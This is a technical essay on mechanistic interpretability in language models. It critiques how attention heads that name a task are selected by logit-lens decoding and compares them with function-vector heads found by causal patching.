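| Prompts | Matches needed at 10% | Chance that a random head passes | Expected among 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6% | 16 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.000002% | 0.00002 |

With ten prompts, a single match is enough to meet the 10% requirement, and sixteen meaningless heads would pass, compared with none at fifty prompts. A percentage threshold therefore means little without the number of prompts, and restricting the analysis to correct answers reduces that number most on the tasks the model does worst.

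### Why random tokens are the wrong comparison

Real heads don't draw tokens at random. Related tokens such as "city" and "cities" tend to score high together because their unembedding vectors are similar. A head also tends to produce the same sort of words across prompts, whether or not they relate to the task. If one of those words is on the list, the head matches repeatedly, which violates the table's assumption of independence.

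In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva classify a head by its weights and require it to encode at least 15% of a relation's known word pairs, such as countries and their capitals. To test whether such a low threshold might pick up similarities between token vectors instead of anything the head had learned, they replaced each layer's head matrices with random ones that had the same average and spread, kept the real token vectors, and ran the same classification. No random matrix passed in Phi-2, two Pythia models or two Llama-3.1 models. In GPT-2 XL, five passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads, so about one in fifty of the heads selected in that model could be an artefact of the token vectors.

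The equivalent for lexical task heads would be to decode random vectors and apply the same word lists. This would account for families of similar tokens, but it would miss the second problem, that the outputs of some trained heads tend to decode to particular words.

On an example-based prompt for the next item in a sequence, for instance, the printed tokens for head (L31, H17) include "following", which is on the next-item list, but also "wrong", "same" and "who". On an antonym prompt, the same head gives "wrong", "such", "that" and "same". The head seems to produce common little words that might come next in a sentence, including "following".

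To find out, one can apply the next-item list to the antonym prompts. If (L31, H17) produced "following" or another listed word on 15% of next-item prompts and on 14% of antonym prompts, it would pass the rule and yet carry next to no information about which task the prompt contains. This makes the same list on prompts of unrelated tasks the better null: it leaves the head, its habits and the token vectors as they are, and changes only the task. If $r_i(T,P)$ is the share of prompts in $P$ on which head $i$ matches list $T$, the quantity of interest is

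$$r_i(T_{\text{task}},P_{\text{task}})-r_i(T_{\text{task}},P_{\text{other}})$$

and a head should have both a large first term and a small second one. Counting the heads that pass on the wrong prompts also gives a rough error rate for the whole set. If 40 heads pass on a task's own prompts and 10 pass with the same list on unrelated ones, perhaps a quarter of the 40 would have passed anyway.

The decoded tokens that Yang and colleagues print already contain several matches of this kind.

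| Head | Prompt | Decoded tokens | Other tasks whose lists they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (L16, H4) | The next item after seventeen is | upcoming, esterday, next, afx, previously | previous item, past tense |
| (L28, H9) | Tell me what comes before 'S'. It's | next, latest, first, which, recent | next item |
| (L21, H1) | The Spanish translation of not is | Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Greek | English to French, English to German |
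| (L22, H29) | What company makes the Game Boy Advance? It's | game, game, company, Game, Game | person to sport |

Head (L28, H9) decodes to "next" when the task is to give the letter *before* S. Perhaps it represents something like order in general, without a direction. It might still help the model, but on this prompt its output doesn't distinguish next from previous.

The comparison task should differ clearly from the task being tested. Two tasks, naming a park's country and naming a landmark's country, have almost the same word lists and questions, so neither can serve as the null for the other. Antonyms are a sensible null for capitals. The prompts should also be in the same style. If one is a list of examples and the other is a written question, they differ in more than the task.

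### Words copied from the prompt

Instruction-based prompts usually contain words on the list. In 14 of the 17 tasks, every instruction template that Yang and colleagues give contains at least one listed word, ignoring case. For example, all six templates for capitals contain "capital", and all six for products contain "company". A head that only copies a prominent word from the prompt to the last position would pass the test on all of these templates. Head (L23, H6), whose printed tokens are all spellings of "capital", may be such a head.

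A head that copies the word "capital" to the last position could be an important part of how the model follows the instruction, because the later layers need that word. But a match produced by copying is weak evidence that the head encodes the task in a form that doesn't depend on how the prompt is worded.

The antonym task is a cleaner test of whether a head copies its words from the prompt. Only one of its six templates, the one that asks for "the opposite of the word in the question", contains a listed word. The others use "antonym" or "antithesis". Head (L13, H22) decodes to "opposite" and "reverse" on "The antonym of push is", so it can't have copied either word from that prompt. Most tasks could have templates that avoid the listed words. For example, "Which company makes" can become "Who makes", and "the capital of" can become "the seat of government of".

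Example-based prompts contain no instruction, but a head can still copy words from the examples. The examples for the park task contain many phrases like "Hirkan National Park: Azerbaijan". On one such prompt, (L24, H23) decodes to several spellings of "national", and a row for (L23, H25) includes "federal", "national" and "nation". "Nation" is on the word list. It may describe the kind of answer required, or it may just be a near neighbour of "National", which the prompt repeats four times. Prompts about parks without "National" in their names would distinguish these two explanations.

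A more direct test is to put a listed word into a prompt where it doesn't name the task. On "The mayor of the city of Osaka is", a head that copies words should produce "city", while a head that encodes the task should produce something like "mayor" or "politician".

### Fragments, product names and broad words

Long words can be split into pieces, so a head may decode only to "equival" or "oppos". Exact matching rejects such a head, although the intended word is obvious. Accepting the beginnings of listed words would fix this but introduce other errors. If "antonym" were on the list, "ant" would count, though it begins many other words too. On an antonym prompt, (L25, H14) decodes to "Rev", "rev" and ".rev", which could be the start of "reverse" but may equally be the start of "revoke", since one of the examples in the prompt is "revoke: grant". Accepting tokens that contain a listed word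 causes similar problems. On a question about the letter before S, (L20, H29) decodes to "BeforeEach", a software testing term that would match "before".

A compromise is to accept a fragment only if it begins a listed word and has at least five letters. Among the printed tokens, this rule keeps "oppos", "equiv", "occup" and "compan", and rejects "ant", "rev", "pl" and "op". The five-letter minimum is arbitrary. It suits these English tokens, but Chinese words would need a different rule.

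The Game Boy prompt shows how the subject of a question can supply a listed word. The task is to name a company, and (L22, H29) produces "company" in third place, but it also produces four forms of "game". A researcher looking for sport heads would count this as a match, because 12 of the 19 entries on their list are forms of "game". The word presumably comes from the product's name or purpose instead. This matters if the dataset has many products of one type. If more than a tenth of the products were consoles, heads that produce "game" on them could pass the second stage on the wrong task.

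Some list entries are broad enough to match unrelated heads. On the instrument list, 12 of the 18 entries are forms of "device", but none of the printed tokens for that task is a form of "device". The heads produce "instrument", "instruments", or the names of instruments. The "device" entries may find a few more heads further down the rankings or in other models, but they would also match any head that responds to electronics.

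"Last" is worse, because it can mean either the one before, as in "last Tuesday", or the final one. When the prompt asks for the day before Saturday by way of examples, head (L15, H7) decodes to "dit", "akhir", a Chinese character (glossed in the paper as "tighten"), "odd" and "last". "Akhir" is Malay for "end", so "last" more likely means "final" here, and the match is probably false. This is clear only from the neighbouring tokens, which is a good reason to look at the full top ten for at least a sample of the selected heads. An automatic version would drop each broad entry in turn and count how many heads leave the set.

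### What a 10% threshold lets in

A head gets the same label whether it produces a listed task word on every prompt or on only one in ten. This may be why some of Yang and colleagues' examples of lexical task heads look unconvincing. For "The past tense of adapt is", they include (L4, H26), whose top five tokens are "awa", "ondo", "imeter", "early" and "im". None of these is on the list. The head might have a listed token in sixth to tenth place, or it might qualify through other prompts.

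When prompts come from several templates, the low threshold can admit a head that responds to only one of them. If the prompts are split evenly among six antonym templates and just one of them contains "opposite", a head that only copies that word will match on 16.7% of prompts. That is enough for it to be included in the set for instruction-based prompts as a whole. Requiring the head to reach the threshold separately on each template, or on at least four of the six, prevents this.

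A low threshold still has advantages. The lens is noisy on single prompts, so a head that carries the task in much the same form every time may have a listed word in its top ten only some of the time, and a strict threshold would discard it. A strict threshold would also make the set of heads depend more on the word list, since a head that alternates between "city", "town" and "urban" matches only some of the time if just one of them is listed. Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by publishing each head's match rate and letting readers apply their own cut-off, or by weighting heads by that rate in later experiments.

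The rule also doesn't account for how strongly a head writes. *VISIT* (2023) compared the top 50 tokens of individual heads with those of the whole attention block, and found that only the few heads with the largest output norms shared many of these tokens with the block. A minimum norm, set relative to the other heads in the same layer, would exclude the heads with the weakest output.

### What a list of names misses

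Any list leaves out some reasonable words. On an example-based prompt about products, (L22, H10) decodes to "manufacturing" and "manufacture", but the list has only "manufacturers". On a previous-item prompt, the top two tokens of (L20, H29) are spellings of "yesterday", which aptly describes going back one day. The head qualifies only because "previous" appears lower down. Longer lists would help with cases like these but would also produce more false matches.

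Some tasks have no obvious name. Yang and colleagues gave the model pairs of numbers in which the answer was always the even one, such as [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4. The heads they report produce "pair", "two", "duo" and "couple" rather than "even". These words could express evenness, since an even number divides into pairs, or they could describe the input, a list of two numbers. Decoding the same heads on prompts where the answer is always the *first* number would help distinguish these readings, because those prompts also contain pairs. If "pair" appears there too, it describes the input format.

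The heads reported for the first-number task also need to be checked on unrelated prompts. Head (L17, H26) decodes to "first", "starting" and "beginning", which seem to fit the task, but it also gives "starting", "beginning", "initial" and "early" on "The past tense of adapt is", a prompt that has nothing to do with picking the first item of a list.

If the logit lens decodes a head's output poorly, no choice of $n$, $k$, $p$ or word list can help. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) identifies mismatched coordinates as the primary limitation of projecting internal vectors onto the vocabulary, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook components that don't decode to readable words. Finding heads that have an effect but no readable output requires a different selection method.

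### A checklist

1. Write the word list before decoding any heads, or take it from prompts that play no further part. Add spelling variants by program, and publish the result.
2. State $n$, $k$ and $p$ together with the number of prompts for each template. Use at least 50 prompts per style.
3. Apply the $p$ threshold to each template separately.
4. Run the same list on prompts of several unrelated tasks in the same style, and report how many heads pass there.
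5. Include prompts that contain no listed word and no close relative of one.
6. Read the full top ten for a sample of selected heads, and remove list entries that match in the wrong sense.
7. Record each head's match rate and output norm.
8. Repeat the selection with a second list and a stricter threshold, and report how many of the same heads remain.

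## Comparing head sets across prompts, tasks and selection methods

For every task, the selection rule gives two sets of heads, one from instruction-based prompts and one from example-based prompts. A large overlap between them suggests that the model encodes a task such as "give the capital" at least partly in the same place whether it is told what to do or shown examples. Yang and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on average 73% of a task's lexical task heads belong to both sets. Researchers who choose heads by their effect on the answer, rather than by decoded words, have found much less overlap between the same two prompt styles.

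### What the 73% measures

Yang and colleagues counted only correctly answered prompts. This is sensible, since a prompt that fails may never have triggered the task, but it means the figure describes only successful runs. If the model gets 90% of the example-based prompts right and 25% of the instruction-based ones, the head set for instructions comes from the minority of wordings and query words that worked.

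The percentage also needs a denominator. Let $I$ be the set of heads from instruction-based prompts and $E$ the set from example-based prompts. There are at least three candidates:

$$\frac{|I\cap E|}{|I|},\qquad \frac{|I\cap E|}{|E|},\qquad \frac{|I\cap E|}{|I\cup E|}$$

The phrase "lexical task heads for a given task" suggests the third formula, which divides by the number of heads found in either style, but Yang and colleagues don't give the formula. The choice makes little difference if both sets have 30 heads, because 73% means 22 shared heads under the first two formulas and about 25 under the third. It matters much more when the sets differ in size. With 40 instruction heads, 25 example heads and 20 in common, the three formulas give 50%, 80% and 44%.

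Whichever formula they used, chance can't explain the result. Two sets of 30 heads drawn blindly from the model's 1,024 would share

$$\frac{30\times 30}{1024}\approx 0.9$$

heads on average. Blind draws are a weak comparison, though, because lexical task heads sit mostly in the middle and late layers. If we draw only from the 608 heads in layers 13 to 31, the expected number rises to 1.5. To expect 22 shared heads, we would have to draw both sets from a pool of just 41.

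Sampling noise lowers the overlap. With 50 prompts per style, a head needs at least five matches to pass. A head whose true rate of producing a task word is 10% in both styles gets them 57% of the time, so it passes in both styles 32% of the time and in only one 49% of the time. A set with many such borderline heads would show a modest overlap for this reason alone. One could measure the effect by splitting the instruction-based prompts in half and comparing the heads found in each half. If the halves shared only 80% of their heads, then 73% between styles would be close to the highest overlap one could expect.

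Yang and colleagues charted the same overlap in six instruction-tuned models, two each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The 73% average is for the smaller Llama model only. Comparisons between models also need to account for chance overlap, which is smaller in models with more heads. Two random sets of 30 heads would share an average of 1.3 heads in gemma-2-9b-it, which has 672 heads, and 0.2 in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 5,120.

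### One word list for two prompt styles

Using a single word list for both styles makes overlap more likely, because some heads produce a listed word whatever the prompt. Such a head enters both sets without carrying any information about the task. Suppose each set has 30 heads, 22 of them shared, and six of the shared ones are of this kind. Without those six, 16 of 24 heads are shared, and the overlap falls from 73% to 67%. Such heads could therefore account for some of the overlap, but they would have to be very common to account for most of it. Running the list on prompts from unrelated tasks would show how common they are.

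The list also limits the comparison to heads whose outputs decode to the expected words. A second group of heads could encode the task in some other form and differ completely between instructions and examples without changing the overlap figure. The 73% therefore applies only to heads that name the task, not to everything the model represents about it.

On the other hand, a single list guarantees that a head in both sets writes something similar under both styles, because it has produced a word from the same short list each time. With two separate lists, the overlap would guarantee only that the head has the same location.

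A different problem with instruction-based prompts is that they usually contain the task word. A head that only copies "capital" to the last position passes on these prompts but fails on a list of countries and cities. Such heads enlarge the instruction set but not the example set, which lowers the overlap under the first and third formulas. Suppose the instruction set has 40 heads, ten of which only copy, and the example set has 30. If the sets share 26 heads, 65% of the instruction heads reappear with examples, but 87% of the example heads reappear with instructions. The second percentage is more informative because it is a share of the heads that named the task when the task word wasn't in the prompt.

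Matches on example-based prompts are thus the stronger evidence, and some of the best come from the antonym task. On "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push:", head (L13, H22) decodes to "reverse", "opposite" and the Vietnamese and Chinese words for "reverse", none of which are in the prompt. The head decodes to the same two English words on the instruction-based version. For translation, head (L24, H3) decodes to "French" and "France" on an example-based prompt that contains French words but not the name of the language.

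Copying could still play a subtler part. By the middle layers, the residual stream at "Seoul" presumably contains the information that Seoul is a city. A head could write "cities" by collecting this information from the example answers on an example-based prompt, and from the word "city" on an instruction-based one. The two styles would then share the head, but the model would have identified the task earlier, and perhaps differently in each style. Yang and colleagues expect this early stage to differ, because the model must infer the task from examples, whereas instructions state it. The attention weights of (L16, H25) on both prompts would show which positions it collects this information from. This explanation fits antonyms less well, since nothing about the word "wide" on its own suggests "opposite". The information would have to come from a position where the model has already compared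 "wide" with "narrow".

### The same heads write different words

Similar tasks also share heads. Yang and colleagues compared each task's instruction head set with every other task's example head set. They report that different questions about facts share a significant portion of their heads, while unrelated tasks often use distinct sets. But a shared head usually doesn't write the same thing for each task.

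| Head | Task | Some of the decoded words |
|---|---|---|
| (L16, H25) | country to capital | cities, towns |
| (L16, H25) | product to producer | companies, firms |
| (L16, H25) | park to country | countries, nations |
| (L17, H4) | country to capital | cities, town |
| (L17, H4) | product to producer | companies, organisation |
| (L17, H4) | person to occupation | profession, roles |
| (L24, H3) | English to German | German, Germany |
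| (L24, H3) | English to Spanish | Spanish, Spain |
| (L13, H22) | antonym | opposite, reverse |
| (L13, H22) | singular to plural | multiple |

Heads (L16, H25) and (L17, H4) seem to carry the kind of thing the prompt asks for, and (L24, H3) seems to carry the language. Each works like a labelled slot that the model fills differently for each task. Head (L13, H22) is harder to describe this way because antonyms and plurals are only loosely related, in that both involve changing one word into another. The head may have two unrelated uses.

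So we can't tell which task the model is doing from a list of head numbers alone. If we knew only that (L16, H25) and (L17, H4) had produced task words, we couldn't tell whether the task was about capitals or producers. We would have to look at the words or the heads' output vectors.

This also affects how we should read the 73%. Suppose the instruction heads for capitals share 73% with the example heads for capitals, and 60% with the example heads for parks. Most of the overlap would then come from heads that serve any question about a place, and only 13 percentage points would be due to the task being the same. The comparison with parks is demanding in one respect, because a head counts only if it matches two different word lists. The park and landmark tasks have nearly identical lists, so they should overlap nearly as much as a task does with itself.

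### Heads selected by their effect

Todd and colleagues select heads by the patching experiment described earlier, without decoding anything. For each task $t$, they first average head $j$ of layer $\ell$ over a set $P_t$ of example-based prompts that the model answers correctly:

$$\bar{\mathbf{a}}^{\,t}_{\ell j}=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}\mathbf{a}_{\ell j}(p)$$

The head's causal indirect effect is the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$ when this average replaces the head's output on a prompt $\tilde p$ with shuffled answers:

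$$\mathrm{CIE}(\mathbf{a}_{\ell j}\mid\tilde p)=f\big(\tilde p\mid \mathbf{a}_{\ell j}:=\bar{\mathbf{a}}^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

If the correct antonym has a probability of 5% on the shuffled prompt and 12% after the replacement, the effect is 0.07. The last step averages this effect over the $n_t$ shuffled prompts of each task, and then over all $M$ tasks:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(\mathbf{a}_{\ell j})=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\left(\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\mathrm{CIE}(\mathbf{a}_{\ell j}\mid\tilde p_{t,i})\right)$$

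The heads with the highest averages are the function-vector heads. Todd and colleagues kept 20 of them in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 100 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Unlike the lexical task heads, they are the same for every task. In GPT-J, they are mainly in the early-middle layers and attend mostly to the answers in the examples. Adding the sum of their average outputs to the residual stream raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks from 39.1% to 90.8% when the examples had shuffled answers, and from 5.5% to 57.5% when there were no examples.

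Adding a vector to a model can have a large effect even if the model doesn't normally depend on it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) therefore compared the effects of removing function-vector heads and induction heads. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, and researchers had often credited them with a model's ability to learn from examples. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of the top heads of each kind with their averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt.

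The two kinds of head were correlated, which complicated the comparison. Their top 2% lists had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others, but in most models a typical function-vector head scored around the 90th to 95th percentile as an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, removing heads of one kind but leaving in place any that were also among the top heads of the other kind. In models with over a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The gap between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model they were about equal.

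Yin and Steinhardt's result is good evidence that models rely on function-vector heads when they learn a task from examples, but it doesn't measure how much other heads contribute. If a model needs two groups of heads in sequence, removing either group destroys the performance, so each appears to account for all of it. Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads and random heads, so lexical task heads may also be necessary.

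### Function-vector heads for instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the causal method to instructions. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they used three other kinds of uninformative prompt: random tokens about as probable as the real instruction, an unrelated passage of text, and an instruction for a different task. Llama-3.1-405B wrote the real instructions from worked examples, and for each task they kept the five with which the model under study did best. They averaged each head's score over the three baselines and over short and long instructions.

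They then took the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples. The two lists share seven heads in each Llama-3.2-3B model (base and instruction-tuned) and only four in each Llama-3.1-8B model. Two random lists of 20 heads from an 8B model would share about 0.4 heads on average, and four or more less than once in a thousand draws. The overlap is therefore more than chance would explain, but far smaller than the 73% for lexical task heads in the same 8B model.

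A fixed cut-off of 20 probably exaggerates the difference. The top heads for examples have much higher causal scores than the top heads for instructions, which suggests that the effect of an instruction is spread over more heads. When many heads have similar small scores, chance partly determines which ones fill the last places on the list.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the number of shared heads. They chose heads using one prompt style and took those heads' average outputs from the other. Accuracy was lower than when both steps used the same style, but the drop was usually smaller when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples than in the reverse case. Heads with the lowest causal scores, or heads unrelated to either list, gave accuracy no better than the baseline. The instruction heads therefore seem to contribute to performance on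 example-based prompts, even though most of them rank outside the top 20 for those prompts.

Most models did better with both function vectors added at once than with either alone, which could mean that the two vectors carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may just come from adding a larger vector.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

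Instruction tuning affects the two kinds of head differently. Most lexical task heads are already present in the base models, as the head counts showed, and Yang and colleagues found that these heads have comparable causal effects in the base and tuned models.

Tuning doesn't change how many function-vector heads instructions and examples share, but it changes where the other instruction heads are. Davidson and colleagues found that these were several layers deeper on average than the heads for examples in the base models, but at almost the same depth in the tuned models. Function vectors from instructions also work much better in the tuned models. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, these vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, but improved little after the final reinforcement-learning stage.

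The base models' weakness comes partly from their own instruction vectors. When Davidson and colleagues added a tuned model's instruction vector to its base version, accuracy rose substantially in three of the base models, in some cases nearly to the tuned model's level. It helped little or not at all in the Llama-3.2 models. So at least some base models can already act on a good instruction vector but are poor at producing one. Together with the findings on lexical task heads, this suggests that a base model may recognise and name the task in an instruction without this affecting its answer much. That is speculative, since the two groups of researchers measured different heads with different prompts.

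### Why the two methods find different heads

Yang and colleagues extracted the top 20 function-vector heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a single set for all tasks, and found that few of them are also lexical task heads. The two overlap results are therefore compatible, since lexical task heads can be mostly the same for instructions and examples even if function-vector heads mostly differ between them.

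The simplest explanation for why heads that name the task rank so low by causal effect is that a head can have either property without the other. One head can write "cities" too weakly to affect the output, while another can write a vector that decodes to noise but that a later MLP turns into the right answer. The details of the causal method also disadvantage lexical task heads in at least three ways.

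First, shuffling the answers doesn't remove all information about the task. If the prompt pairs Japan with London and England with Seoul, the answers are still cities, so a head that writes "cities" may do so on the shuffled prompt as well. Replacing its output with the usual average would then change almost nothing, and its score would be near zero. In Todd and colleagues' results, shuffled examples still help GPT-J, which answers 39.1% of queries correctly after them but only 5.5% with no examples. The same applies to translation, since shuffled French words are still French, but much less to antonyms, because a shuffled list of words gives no hint of opposites. If this explanation is right, lexical task heads for antonyms should have higher causal scores than those for capitals.

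Averaging over tasks is a second disadvantage. A head that raises the probability of the correct answer by 0.20 on four of 40 tasks and does nothing on the rest has an average effect of 0.02, so it ranks below a head that adds 0.05 on every task. The method therefore favours heads that help on every task, while Yang and colleagues select heads separately for each task. A fairer comparison would rank heads by their causal effect on the capitals task alone and then check how many of the top ones write "city".

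Third, the causal method replaces one head at a time. If twenty heads all write some version of "opposite", restoring one may not change the answer, and each will score low even if the group matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues get effects of between 10% and 90% of task performance by patching all of a task's lexical heads together and scaling them up.

Comparing only the top heads in two rankings can also make the rankings look more separate than they are, as it did with induction heads. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) provide another example in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They looked for heads whose output depends on the concept, such as "antonym", and not on the prompt's format. They gave models seven concepts in three formats: open-ended examples in English, the same type in another language, and multiple-choice examples. They measured the cosine similarity between each head's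 outputs on every pair of prompts, and scored the head by how well high similarity coincided with a shared concept. They then compared this ranking with the causal one.

| Heads taken from each ranking | Shared in Llama-3.1 8B | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 28 | 9.8 |

The two methods seem unrelated when each selects 20 heads, but when each selects 50 or 100, their selections overlap about three to five times as much as chance would predict. The overlap is smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where the methods share no heads in the top 20 and six in the top 100. We have only the top-20 comparison for lexical task heads and function-vector heads, so their rankings could still be moderately correlated further down.

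Opiełka and colleagues also found that the same function-vector heads can produce very different outputs. When they patched averages from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice prompts, the method picked out the same heads as before, but the function vectors for one concept were nearly orthogonal between the two formats. Counting shared heads can therefore overstate what two prompts have in common, and for function vectors, the four or seven shared heads in the Llama models may not carry the same signal. Davidson and colleagues compared the outputs of their shared heads for instructions and examples and found that they grow more similar in later layers.

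The heads that respond to a concept in every format seem similar to lexical task heads, but adding their summed output to a model has a different effect. It did little on prompts that gave no indication of the task, and helped mainly when the prompt already contained the concept alongside a competing one. Adding the output of Yang and colleagues' heads raised accuracy even on prompts as bare as "Japan:". The two groups also varied different things, since all three of Opiełka and colleagues' formats use examples and none states the task as an instruction.

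Davidson and colleagues limit their negative conclusion to function vectors and note that they can't prove that no common representation exists. The lexical task heads are a reasonable candidate for one, though a partial one, because on some tasks they recover only about a tenth of the performance and the rest must come from elsewhere.

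## Testing whether the selected heads carry the task

When head (L16, H25) writes "cities", later layers may or may not use that signal to find "Tokyo". Decoding can't show which, because it stops at the head's output. Other ways of reading internal vectors have the same limit. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained simple classifiers on the residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B. At the last token of the examples, a classifier identified which of eight tasks the prompt contained with 100% accuracy. Yet setting the vector at that token to zero in layer 14 left the model's accuracy at 100%. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports a milder mismatch in some of the 25 models it covers, where steering worked less well in the middle layers even though classifiers could still read grammatical features there. Testing whether the model uses a signal therefore requires changing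 the signal and seeing what happens to the answer.

### Inserting the heads' outputs into a bare prompt

Yang and colleagues give the model the heads' outputs without the prompt that produced them. For the capitals task, with $H$ as the set of lexical task heads, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a set $P$ of prompts that pose the task, such as "The capital city of Japan is", and save each head's output $\mathbf{o}^i(x)$ at the last token.
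2. Average the outputs of each head separately.
3. Run the model on a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which names a country but no task. At the last token, replace the output of every head in $H$ with that head's own average, multiplied by a scaling factor $s$.
4. Check whether the model now answers "Tokyo". Repeat for other countries and other values of $s$.

In symbols, the average and the replacement are

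$$\bar{\mathbf{o}}^{\,i}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\mathbf{o}^i(x),\qquad \mathbf{o}^i(\text{"Japan:"})\;:=\;s\,\bar{\mathbf{o}}^{\,i}\quad\text{for every } i\in H$$

The bare prompts are ones that the model gets wrong on its own.

This procedure differs from the function-vector method, which sums the heads' averages and adds the total at one layer. *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 20 heads and prompts with instructions. Inserting each head's average at its original place gave higher accuracy in every model, by up to 15.6 percentage points. It also removes the need to search for the best layer.

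Yang and colleagues report that the patched heads account for between 10% and 90% of task performance across the 17 tasks. When they kept the heads and the bare prompts the same, averages from five differently worded instructions and from example-based prompts had similar effects. This is better evidence for a common task signal than the 73% overlap, which showed only that the two prompt styles use many of the same heads, because it suggests that the heads' outputs are also interchangeable, at least in their effect on accuracy. Two different vectors could still produce equal accuracy in different ways, and comparing their directions would help to rule that out.

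### What the currency control rules out

Similar tasks share heads, so the same heads might push the model towards capitals regardless of what they output. To check this, Yang and colleagues saved the capital-city heads' outputs on prompts such as "The currency used in Japan is" and inserted them into "Japan:". The currency outputs did not have the same effect on capitals, so the effect depends on what the heads output as well as on which heads are used.

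The control is demanding because currencies and capitals are both facts about countries. But a currency output may steer the model towards "yen", which would keep it from answering "Tokyo" even if most other disturbances would not. The two sets of output vectors may also differ in length. If the capital-city heads produce shorter vectors on currency prompts, the same factor $s$ gives a weaker push. Rescaling both sets to the same length would remove this difference.

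The test also leaves unclear how much of the task the inserted averages specify. Averaging removes "Tokyo" and "London" as individual answers but keeps whatever the capitals have in common, which may be no more than "a well-known city". That would be enough to produce the right answer for Japan. Testing countries whose capital isn't their best-known city would distinguish "capital" from "well-known city". If the patched model answers "Canberra" to "Australia:", the heads probably carry "capital", but if it answers "Sydney", they carry something closer to "city".

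### Tasks with two steps

Yang and colleagues extended the experiment to three tasks that chain two facts: from a landmark to its country's capital, from a park to its country's capital, and from a product to the chief executive of the company that makes it. For the park task, they found the "country" heads and the "capital" heads separately, then tested the causal effect of both groups. Activating the heads recovered 12 to 50% of performance, depending on the task.

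This result is moderately encouraging because nobody had selected these heads on the two-step task. It gives little evidence about how the model orders the two steps, since the heads write their outputs at the same token. One could also insert each group alone. On "Hirkan National Park:", the country heads should produce "Azerbaijan", and the two groups together should produce "Baku". If the capital heads alone produced "Baku" just as often, inserting the country heads would add nothing, because the model would already be finding the country on its own.

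### Correct and failed prompts

If a model needs the task signal, the signal should be weaker when the model fails. Yang and colleagues compared prompts of the same task that led to correct and incorrect answers. When the answer was correct, more of the shared heads produced task words, and the heads' outputs had a higher average norm.

Part of the difference in head counts could come from how they chose the heads. They kept heads that named the task on at least 10% of *correctly answered* prompts. Suppose some heads name the task on 10% of all prompts, whether the model succeeds or fails. Those that pass the threshold on a sample of 50 correct prompts will have named the task on about 13% of that sample on average. If they are then counted on the same sample, they will appear more active on correct prompts than on failed ones only because of selection. Choosing the heads on half of the correct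 prompts and counting on the other half would avoid this.

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of examples in the prompt. Models usually do better with more examples, and the number of active lexical task heads and the norm of their outputs also rose as examples were added. Accuracy correlated positively with this norm in 14 of the 17 tasks. If a coin toss decided the sign of each correlation, 14 or more would be positive about 0.6% of the time.

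Each point in these correlations represents a number of examples, so anything that grows as the prompt gets longer will correlate with accuracy. That might include the norms of heads unrelated to the task, so a coin toss is the wrong comparison. It would be more informative to measure the same correlation for unrelated heads in the same layers, and to test whether norm and accuracy are still linked among prompts that all have, say, five examples.

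The repair experiment provides causal evidence. Yang and colleagues took prompts that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the lexical task heads' outputs with scaled averages from correctly answered prompts. This corrected some of the answers. The researchers attribute such failures to a task signal too weak to overcome the model's other associations. For example, when asked who produces the Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model may name the film instead of Dodge. A stronger "company" signal should make it answer Dodge.

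Accuracy on these prompts starts at zero, so it can only rise. Some wrong answers will have beaten the right one only narrowly, and almost any disturbance may reverse a few of them. Applying the same change to prompts that the model already answers correctly would help check for this. If the change repaired 30% of the failures and broke 2% of the successes, it would be supplying the missing task information. If it also broke 30% of the successes, it would mostly be changing answers regardless of whether they were right.

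Strict scoring, by contrast, makes an intervention look worse than it is. Pham and colleagues examined 41 wrong predictions on the antonym task after inserting head outputs. In 26 of them, the model gave a synonym of the expected word or a prefix such as "un-" that could have continued into a valid antonym.

### From the task word to the answer

Yang and colleagues propose that lexical task heads work through the answer heads, narrowing a country's many associations down to its capital. To test this, they return to the repair experiment and decode the answer heads while changing $s$. As they turn the lexical task heads up, more answer heads have the correct answer among their top tokens, and the score that each of these heads gives the correct answer rises, as they would expect.

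The structure of attention limits how this can work. A later answer head computes the following at the last position $t$:

$$\mathbf{z}=\sum_{j<t}A_{tj}\,\mathbf{x}_jW_V+A_{tt}\,\mathbf{x}_tW_V$$

The researchers patch only the last position. Information in these models flows only forwards, so the vectors $\mathbf{x}_j$ at earlier positions, including "Japan", stay unchanged. The patch can change the attention weights, which depend on $\mathbf{x}_t$, and what the head copies from the last position itself, but not what the head would copy from "Japan" for a given weight. If a head's matrices turn "Japan" into "kimonos", no task signal at the last position will make the same copy decode to "Tokyo".

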